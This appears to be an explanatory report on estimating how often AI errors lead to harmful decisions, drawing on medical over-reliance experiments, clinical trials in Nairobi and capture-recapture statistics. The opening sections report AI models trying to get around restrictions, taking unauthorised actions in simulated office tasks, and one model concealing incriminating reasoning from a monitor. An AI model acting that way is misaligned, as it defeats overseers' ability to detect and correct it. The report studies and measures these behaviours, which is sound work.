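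A measured rate also depends on the unit counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the attempts were independent, about 5% of tasks with 500 completions would contain at least one attempt.

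In simulated office work that OpenAI made deliberately confusing, GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful or unauthorised in 18.8% of tasks. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8%. The same instructions lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3%. An agent's rate of such actions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when it had to ask for approval.

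OpenAI also simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 tasks that its own employees had given Codex, its coding agent. This is closer to ordinary use, and OpenAI reports that serious misbehaviour was very rare. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. However, a monitor assigned these flags by judging the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Astra's lower count could therefore be partly because the monitor detects less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of its customers.

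### Companies that grade themselves

Only the developers can see most of this data, and they benefit when the error rates are low. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. The changes increased Astra's advantage from about threefold to almost fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the models' performance. That may well be true, but readers of the announcement could not check either set of figures.

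AI companies sometimes disclose findings that are against their own interest. Anthropic's researchers published the study of disempowerment, and the company disclosed the false tip when the police knew nothing about it. But a company decides which behaviour to search for and where to set the threshold, and it often uses one of its own models as the judge. If the judge has the same weaknesses as the model it grades, it can miss that model's false claims. Anthropic has let outside partners use its conversation data to study their own research questions, but they had to use the company's tool.

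## What do experiments show about acting on wrong AI advice?

Researchers have used experiments to study how often people follow wrong AI advice and whether people make more or fewer bad decisions overall once they have the AI. These two questions are easy to confuse.

### Advice that is wrong on purpose

Researchers usually study how people react to wrong advice by deliberately giving them some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls a mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For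 very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a similar test with a chatbot. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

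The physicians given sound suggestions named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed set. But the flawed set included sound advice for three cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got only about 62% of the cases with planted errors right, a drop of 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the drop among those who consulted it was about 41 points.

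The training may still have helped, since the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done alone.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants at Boston Consulting Group did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a problem the researchers expected it to get wrong. About 84% of those without AI solved the problem, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it.

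Wrong AI advice can mislead members of the public even more easily when they know little about the subject. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong.

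In an experiment with 843 people, those without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions and were right 28% of the time. Those who could ask the AI declined 2% and were right 11% of the time. The share of questions answered wrongly therefore rose from under half to about 87%. In another of the experiments, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 points. Someone who admits to not knowing may look the answer up, so becoming less willing to admit it could matter a great deal outside the laboratory. Most experiments can't measure this change in willingness because they make everyone choose an answer.

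Newer models often answered most of these film questions correctly, so the experiments show how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would get it.

### Correct answers that people gave up

None of these percentages is the chance that wrong advice turns a good decision into a bad one, because some people would have gone wrong anyway. To find that chance, researchers can ask people to answer once without advice and again after seeing it. The over-reliance rate is then

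*correct first answers abandoned after wrong advice* ÷ *all correct first answers followed by wrong advice*.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide the necessary numbers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, or 736 in total. After each answer they saw the one given by CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, because CORA made enough of its own. The published totals imply the following:

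| | CORA was right (644) | CORA was wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473, of which 6 became wrong | 48, of which 17 became wrong |
| Physician wrong at first | 171, of which 110 became right | 44, of which none became right |

The over-reliance rate is 17 in 48, or 35%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 22% to 49%. The physicians also gave up six correct answers that CORA had agreed with, but that was only 1.3% of such answers, which suggests that people change their minds for other reasons too rarely to explain the 35%.

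The table also shows how easily a reviewer could blame the AI for too many wrong answers. When CORA was wrong, 61 of the 92 final answers were also wrong. A reviewer who saw only CORA's advice and the final answers might count all 61 as decisions based on an AI error, although in 44 of them the physician had already been wrong before seeing the advice.

The physicians abandoned a correct answer for CORA's wrong one more often when they thought its sources supported it. They did so in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Misleading citations may therefore be more dangerous than no citations. But the physicians judged the sources themselves, and those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources.

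The results of the five experiments are hard to compare directly, because few of them measured all three conditions:

| Experiment | How much of the advice was wrong | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice | Right with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | 80–82% | 20–46% | – |
| Qazi and colleagues, physicians | 3 of 6 suggestions, for half the group | 90.5% | About 62% | – |
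| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants | One task chosen to mislead the AI | – | 60–70% | 84% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, the public | Almost all | – | 11% | 28% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 92 of 736 answers | 90% | 34% | 52% on the same questions |

### Would people do the same at work?

Experiments often plant errors too frequently to reflect how people use AI at work. A physician who catches a bad suggestion in the first half hour of an experiment will probably check the next one more carefully, whereas at work an AI system may be right for weeks and people may stop checking. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found a similar effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

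Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Researchers need to plant answers that are clearly wrong, while AI systems tend to err on hard questions, where users are also unsure. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians working without help were right on 73% of the questions that CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong.

For both reasons, experiments could understate how often people follow wrong advice at work. But participants have less reason to be careful, because no patient suffers if they accept a false suggestion about a written case. When Marcoccia and colleagues put a few cents at stake, people asked the AI less often and the share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Someone's health might be a stronger incentive than that amount of money.

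Real work also brings interruptions and time pressure. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which suggests that people are especially likely to skip checks when mentally overloaded. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no patients waiting. It is therefore hard to know whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low for any particular workplace.

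Older software provides some evidence from practice. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in treating infectious diseases, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

Airports plant errors during real work. Software known as threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that it was a test; otherwise, it records a miss. The airport knows how many false threats it planted, so it can calculate the share that screeners miss. The tests can be rare, and screeners can't relax during them because any threat they see might be real.

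A hospital could copy this by occasionally showing doctors a fake AI suggestion and blocking the order if they accept it. A screener who misses a fake gun endangers nobody, because there is no gun in the bag, but a doctor who accepts a fake suggestion prescribes the wrong drug unless the software blocks the order, and may already have told the patient what to take. Doctors who know some suggestions are fake might also ignore good ones.

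It would be safer to start with work that a second person must approve, such as draft letters that a supervisor signs before they go out. Staff should agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they will happen. If managers used the results to punish individuals, employees would have good reason to refuse or look for ways to recognise the fakes.

### From wrong advice to the total number of mistakes

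The dermatology physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, even though they gave up a third of the correct answers that it contradicted. A count of errors caused by CORA would include 17 of the 736 decisions, or 2.3%. Overall, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong, a net reduction of 87 wrong answers. Someone trying to make CORA safer should study the 17 errors, but a hospital deciding whether to use it would also need to know about the 110 corrected answers.

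Apart from unrelated changes of mind, the net change in bad decisions is

The net loss in accuracy from using AI advice is (*share of cases where only the person is right* × *over-reliance rate*) − (*share where only the AI is right* × *share of its corrections that people accept*).

For CORA, this gives 2.3% minus 14.9%, a fall of 12.6 percentage points. Physicians gave up six answers that CORA agreed with, and counting these reduces the fall to 11.8 points.

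The same habits can lead to worse decisions when people rarely need help. Suppose employees get 2% of their routine decisions wrong and an AI system gets 5% wrong, independently of each other. If the employees respond to advice as the physicians did, the AI will cause 1.7 bad decisions per hundred and prevent 1.2. A study that uses difficult examination questions can therefore find that AI advice helps, even if the same advice would make routine decisions worse.

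AI errors were much rarer in a trial of a system for examining lung tissue, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Pathologists did better with AI more often than they did worse. They did worse in 32 observations, and the researchers attributed 12 of these to adopting an AI error under their strict definition. The over-reliance rate can't be calculated as 12 in 120, or 10%, because the 120 may include tissue samples that the pathologists would have misjudged on their own.

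The net effect also depends on the model and how people use it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with physicians. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the second, published in 2025, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

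### Half the clinicians in Nairobi

Most such trials use written cases, but *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied real visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda had built AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must look at a red warning but can then ignore it.

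Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered about 39,600 visits. (The paper's headline figure is 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

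The paper reports how much the error rates fell and how many visits it took to avoid one error. The rates themselves can be calculated from these:

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative fall | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | About 35% | About 29% | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | About 57% | About 49% | 13% | 13.9 |

The raters found a treatment error in more than half of all visits, but they often disagreed. When two of them judged the same visit, kappa was only 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors, so their agreement was not far above chance. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences between groups, which makes the improvement more impressive. However, the raters saw only the notes, and the tool led clinicians to write longer ones. A clinician who gives the right advice without recording it can appear to have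 made an error, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

Penda also had to persuade clinicians to attend to the tool's warnings. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved. By the end, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% in the group where the tool ran silently. The median visit took about three and a half minutes longer with the tool.

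Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly recover better than the others. Fewer than 40% of patients answered a follow-up call. Among those who did, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of a decision. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the pills they wanted.

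### Better notes, similar patients

A second trial measured patient outcomes more thoroughly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an emergency referral.

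Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 of the patients in the AI group and only 401 in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the result was still compatible with no effect. The estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

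Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI, and found the diagnoses and treatment plans in them more appropriate. These ratings are compatible with similar patient outcomes because many patients in primary care recover even if the doctor makes a mistake, and some serious consequences take longer than two weeks to appear. The trial was also designed to detect a very large effect, a halving of treatment failures.

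### New errors among the corrected ones

The total number of errors can fall even when AI causes some new ones. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records of visits to Penda clinics between July and September 2024. The AI had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, which may include some of those 115, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely absent from the final version.

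If the added and removed risks were equally serious, the tool had a net benefit of 51 cases. But 67 patients had harmful AI advice in their notes. The figure of 67 in 115 (58%) is not an over-reliance rate, because some of the clinicians might have chosen the same treatment without AI.

The number of recommendations judged harmful can depend heavily on who reviews them. In 2024, Penda's own quality team checked 100 random cases from an early version of the tool and found nothing unsafe. If 7.8% of the tool's recommendations had been harmful, the chance that a random sample of 100 contained none would have been less than 1 in 3,000. Either the reviewers used different standards, or the tool or the way it was used must have changed.

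Ignoring good advice can be a bigger problem than following bad advice. In the 2026 patient trial, Agweyu and colleagues had 1,000 red warnings reviewed by experts, who considered 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 warnings fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. An error count limited to harmful AI advice would omit almost all of these cases, although better use of the warnings might have helped many patients.

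### When people ask for themselves

A chatbot can also give good answers without improving its users' decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios, and asked what they would do if they had these problems at home. The choices ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also listed the conditions they suspected. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally used, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

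When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

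The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when tested alone, partly because users left out symptoms. Users then dropped many of the correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

Some users received dangerous advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But many of the failures didn't come from someone following a false answer. An experiment that gives everyone the same wrong advice would miss these failures. The comparison with ordinary search includes them, but it can't show how many bad decisions came from each cause.

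The models are now old, and the participants were not ill. Someone with a severe headache might describe it more fully than a person reading about one, or might be too unwell to type much.

### Law, finance and public offices

Randomised trials of real decisions still seem rare outside health care. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. The trial supports using accurate chatbots, but it doesn't show how many applicants would wrongly lose benefits if caseworkers used a chatbot that is usually accurate.

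In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested law students on realistic legal tasks. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more invented material. Those who used Vincent AI, which searches legal sources, produced about as much invented material as students working without AI. A grade for overall quality would have hidden the increase in invented material with o1-preview. Finance has no obvious equivalent of the Nairobi trials, although banks could randomly assign an AI assistant to some loan officers and compare their decisions with those of the other officers.

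### Consent and rare harms

Researchers need a stronger justification to deliberately give clinicians wrong advice about real patients than to test a tool they expect to help. In the first Penda study, patients had agreed to the clinics' general consent form, and the ethics committee required no further consent because their care did not otherwise change. In the second, patients gave written consent and learned that clinicians would have AI help. Neither consent would clearly cover deliberately wrong advice.

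Withholding a useful tool has risks too. In the first study, AI Consult ran in the background for the comparison group, where researchers recorded its warnings but clinicians could not see them. It repeatedly flagged the danger to a young adult with chest pain, and the patient died. Korom and colleagues think that following the warnings might have prevented the death. When the study began, nobody knew whether the tool would do more good than harm. In future studies, researchers could show the most urgent warnings to all clinicians, but this would make the two groups more alike and the tool's benefit harder to measure.

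Detecting rare harms takes far larger trials than detecting changes in ordinary mistakes. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in events such as hospital admission and death would take more than 100,000 patients. Checking doctors' notes for small changes can't replace a trial of that size. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), specialists received AI help before consultations, and a statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of other specialists. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not copy the AI, but a classifier that looks for general patterns could easily miss a few doctors who copied a wrong diagnosis.

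Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events in the second Penda trial to AI Consult, but the AI group had only 4,693 patients in the main analysis. When researchers observe no cases among *n* patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, or one in 1,560 here. At that rate, the 400,000 visits Penda handles each year would include about 256 serious harms.

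## Can incomplete sources be combined into one estimate?

Tests and logs can show how often AI answers are wrong, and experiments can show how often people follow wrong answers, but multiplying the two may not give the number of bad decisions. Researchers could use the overlap between lists of known cases to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them, or they could give only an upper and a lower limit on the total.

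### Multiplying the steps

The number of consequential decisions based on AI errors in a year is

*answers* × P(consequential) × P(wrong | consequential) × P(unnoticed | wrong) × P(acted on | unnoticed)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each probability applies only to answers that have passed all the earlier steps. To count harm instead of decisions, researchers would add one more factor. The numbers below are invented, for a medium-sized country:

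| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers in a year | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 |
| Share that bears on a consequential decision | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Share of those that is wrong | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Share of the wrong answers that nobody notices | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Share of the unnoticed errors that someone acts on | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| **Decisions based on AI errors** | **8,000** | **3.6 million** | **450** |

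None of the five ranges is especially wide, but the high total is 450 times the low one.

The true values for all five steps are unlikely to be at the low ends of their ranges at once. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the mistakes in the five steps are independent, the 95% range for the total is about 41,000 to 700,000, still a 17-fold spread. The mistakes may not be independent, though. For example, if all the rates came from studies of unusually careful volunteers, several would be too low at the same time.

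The table is more useful for deciding what to measure next. Knowing the exact number of answers would narrow the 450-fold range only to 225-fold, while knowing the exact share of wrong answers would narrow it to 90-fold.

### Rates that don't belong together

The formula works only if each rate describes the cases that remain after the previous step. Published rates almost never do, because one team tests a model on difficult questions, another plants errors in written medical cases, and a third surveys office workers.

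Suppose people ask an assistant 9,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. It gets 1% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong, for 490 wrong answers in total. Users miss 10% of the errors on easy questions and 80% of those on hard ones, so 329 errors go unnoticed. One team correctly measures the overall error rate as 4.9%. Another plants errors in answers to easy questions and correctly finds that users miss 10% of them. Combining these two accurate figures gives an estimate of 49 unnoticed errors, about one-seventh of the actual number.

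Real users probably miss more errors on hard questions. In the dermatology experiment, physicians working alone did much worse on the questions that the AI also got wrong. Other mismatches raise the estimate, because people may check an answer about their heart medication more carefully than one about a film. Researchers can avoid some of this bias by calculating the product separately for each kind of question and adding the results, but then they need every rate for every kind.

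Mengesha and colleagues had to combine mismatched figures to estimate how often chatbots mishandled conversations about suicide. They multiplied estimates of weekly users, the American share of those users (about 18%), the share who have such conversations in a given week (0.15%) and the share of bad responses. The last two figures were for ChatGPT only. The researchers roughly estimated that their totals could be off in either direction by a factor of two for harmful conversations and 1.5 for all conversations about suicide.

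Their method is more reliable for comparing two years than for giving a total. If OpenAI's 0.15% is half the true share in both years, both totals are half of what they should be, but the ratio between them is correct.

They also sensibly publish no estimate when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. For wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches, they found a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years. State and local police run most of the searches, but nobody has counted those, so the researchers classified the trend as unknown.

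### A formula for automation

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give a formal version of the product, with losses in money:

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

The expected loss per decision is the probability that the system fails (F), times the probability that a failure leads to harm (H), times the average size of the loss (S). The level of automation (A) ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the worst of three factors: who makes the decision, how easily people can override the system, and how fast they detect a failure.

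In the paper's invented example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month and its system fails on 3% of them. With little human oversight, 85% of the failures cause harm, at an average cost of $50,000. That makes 25.5 harmful cases and an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. If staff review the larger applications and only 15% of the failures get through, there are 4.5 harmful cases and the expected loss falls to $225,000, even though the system's failure rate is still 3%.

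Srivastava and Sah call the framework Bayesian because an organisation could start with a rough estimate of the probability of harm and revise it as incidents accumulate. But they assume that harm occurs only when the system fails, which leaves out cases where people misread or ignore a correct answer, as many members of the public did in the experiment with medical scenarios. They also assume that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation, and acknowledge that this would be wrong if companies test highly automated systems more thoroughly. To make the middle term measurable, they further assume that every failure the system carries out causes harm, so a loan refusal that the bank reversed the next morning would count as harm.

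The paper contains no measured value for the middle term. Its one real case is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The paper assumes that the firm could have lost $500 million and that 90% of such failures would cause harm, and concludes that the probability of failure was about 98%. This figure can't be a valid estimate of how often such software fails, because it is calculated from a single failure. The same calculation for a software release that went well would give zero.

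According to the paper, researchers still need two kinds of data to separate failures from the harm they cause: the number of deployments behind the recorded incidents, and either tests with known error rates or logs of near misses. They also need to know how automated each system was at the time of the incident, which the AI Incident Database and most similar classifications don't record. The paper suggests collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation.

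### Counting what every list missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of events.

Suppose two organisations keep lists of decisions based on AI errors (the numbers are again invented). One list has 200 events, the other has 150, and 30 are on both. The second list therefore contains 15% of the events on the first. If it also contains 15% of all events, there are 150 ÷ 0.15 = 1,000 in total. In general, the estimate is

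*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of events on both. The formula tends to overshoot when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's correction:

(201 × 151) ÷ 31 − 1 ≈ 978

Together, the lists contain 320 different events, so they missed about 660. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 700 to 1,260.

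*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the three usual assumptions. The lists must be independent, so that being on one does not change an event's chance of being on the other. The set of events must not change while people compile the lists. Every event must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Researchers must also recognise when two entries describe the same event. If they overlooked ten of the 30 matches, the simple estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

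Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Suppose both organisations find their events in newspapers, which have covered only 300 events. The first list has 200 of these, or two thirds, so it should also contain two thirds of the 150 events on the second list, an overlap of 100. The estimate is then 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, which is the number of events the newspapers covered, and it would be the same whether the true total was 1,000 or 100,000.

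Mengesha and colleagues think that two public databases of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, probably share many sources. Adding AIAAIC as a third list would not help much, because all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, according to Jiao and colleagues. With three lists, researchers can estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other, but they still can't detect events that had no chance of reaching any of them.

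### Killings by American police

The same problem arose when the US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated how many people the police had killed from 2003 to 2009 and in 2011. It had two official lists, which shared 1,681 deaths. Another 1,939 were only on the first list and 1,704 only on the second. Assuming the lists were independent, the bureau estimated a total of 7,427 deaths, including 2,103 on neither list.

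But Ball and Lum pointed out in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that 26 states had found deaths for one of the lists solely through public media. A killing that journalists covered was probably more likely to be on the other list too. In *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, Lum and Ball (2015) therefore measured how strongly lists of killings depended on each other in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, using at least three lists for each country. Applying those values to the American data raised the estimate to about 10,000 killings and the share that went unrecorded from 28% to 47%.

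The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that record-keeping in the United States resembles record-keeping in five countries with violent conflicts. Nobody has comparable values for AI errors.

Combining lists of different kinds gives a more convincing estimate. Pacific Standard's *How Many People Are Really Killed by Police in the United States?* describes a study that matched official death records with The Counted, a database built from media reports. The media database had about twice as many cases as the official records but still missed up to 7%. Death records exist whether or not journalists report the death, but there is no similar record of people wrongly refused housing by a council because of a chatbot.

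Sun and colleagues offer a way to proceed when independence is doubtful. Instead of choosing one value for the dependence between the lists, researchers choose a range. With two lists, the number of missed events is

*odds ratio* × (*only on the first* × *only on the second* ÷ *on both*)

An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. A ratio of 3 means the odds of being on the second list are three times as high for events on the first list as for other events. In the original invented example, the part in brackets is 170 × 120 ÷ 30 = 680. If the ratio is between 1 and 3, the lists missed between 680 and 2,040 events, and the total is between 1,000 and 2,360.

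Anyone using a value of 3 still has to justify it. Lum and Ball's correction amounts to a ratio of about 2.4. In the newspaper example, a true total of 1,000 would make the ratio 15, while a true total of 100,000 would make it almost 2,000, and nobody can tell from the two lists which is right.

### Six conditions, tested on an agent's logs

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture as a way to count AI agents' actions that were missing from every log, using cases where the true number was known. In the main experiment, software replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro interrupted the delivery of two kinds of log for 15 to 45 seconds. A third record showed the system's final state, such as a changed customer file.

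When the estimate used all three records, the 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. If those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's target of 90%. When the estimate used only the two logs affected by the same interruption, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Combining two incident databases that miss the same unreported events has much the same weakness.

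From this and four earlier studies, Theodoro derives six conditions:

1. No trustworthy counter already numbers every action. (If one does, researchers should use it.)
2. Researchers can match records of the same action exactly.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whichever route the agent used, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others.
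5. Actions that the similar logs lose together are as visible in that different record as all other actions.
6. The margin of error allows for logs losing many consecutive records.

Readers cannot tell from the estimate alone whether a condition has failed. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The 95% range then contained the true value only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Checking the conditions requires examining how the organisation produces its records.

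All the data in these studies are synthetic and come from artificial tasks. Theodoro simulated the lost records in the first four studies and deliberately caused the interruptions in the fifth. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how much real companies' logs miss. The method counts actions, so someone would still have to judge which were wrong.

A good estimate of the number of events can still leave out how many people they affected. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them together. A study of AI errors would similarly need to estimate both the errors and the decisions they lead to, because a single error can affect many decisions.

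### Limits instead of a single number

The economist Charles Manski has argued that researchers should first work out what they can conclude from the data without strong assumptions. Suppose an office makes 10,000 AI-assisted decisions. Reviewers check the 500 that someone has questioned and find that 25 (5%) rested on an AI error. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.25%, if none of the other 9,500 decisions rested on an AI error, to 95.25%, if all of them did. This range is 95 percentage points wide because reviewers did not check 95% of the decisions.

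If the questioned decisions were at least as likely to be wrong as the others, the overall error rate can't be above 5%. This modest assumption narrows the range to 0.25–5% without requiring the office to guess how many errors it missed.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied this reasoning early in the pandemic, when only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test. The test results alone gave almost no information about the other 99.5%. By assuming that tested people were more likely to be infected than untested people, they could place the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. The upper limit stayed so high partly because they allowed for up to 40% of the negative results to be wrong.

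Reviewers' mistakes widen the range in the same way. If up to 10% of the 475 decisions that reviewers cleared in the invented office were based on AI errors, the upper limit would rise from 5% to 14.5%.

For the Medicare Advantage refusals, the same assumption would be that appealed refusals were at least as likely to be wrong as the rest, which would lower the upper limit from 97.8% to 80.7%. This is plausible but not certain, because people may appeal when a treatment is expensive, whether or not they have a good case, and those who don't know the rules may accept the worst decisions.

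The limits are even less informative if researchers have reports but no total number of decisions. With 50 confirmed cases, the true number is at least 50 and has no upper limit. If between 1% and 20% of cases get reported, the total is between 250 and 5,000. The reliability of that range depends on the evidence for the 1% and 20% figures.

### Borrowing a multiplier

A full audit somewhere else could supply that evidence. Suppose auditors check every AI-assisted decision in ten hospitals and find 400 that rested on an AI error, of which staff had reported 20. That is 20 cases for every report. A neighbouring region with 300 reports and no audit would then have an estimated 6,000 cases.

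Even if both regions report in the same way, chance could put the multiplier between about 13 and 31. If staff in the second region report 15% of cases instead of 5%, its true total is 2,000, and if they report 2%, it is 15,000. The first region's multiplier would give an estimate of 6,000 in either case.

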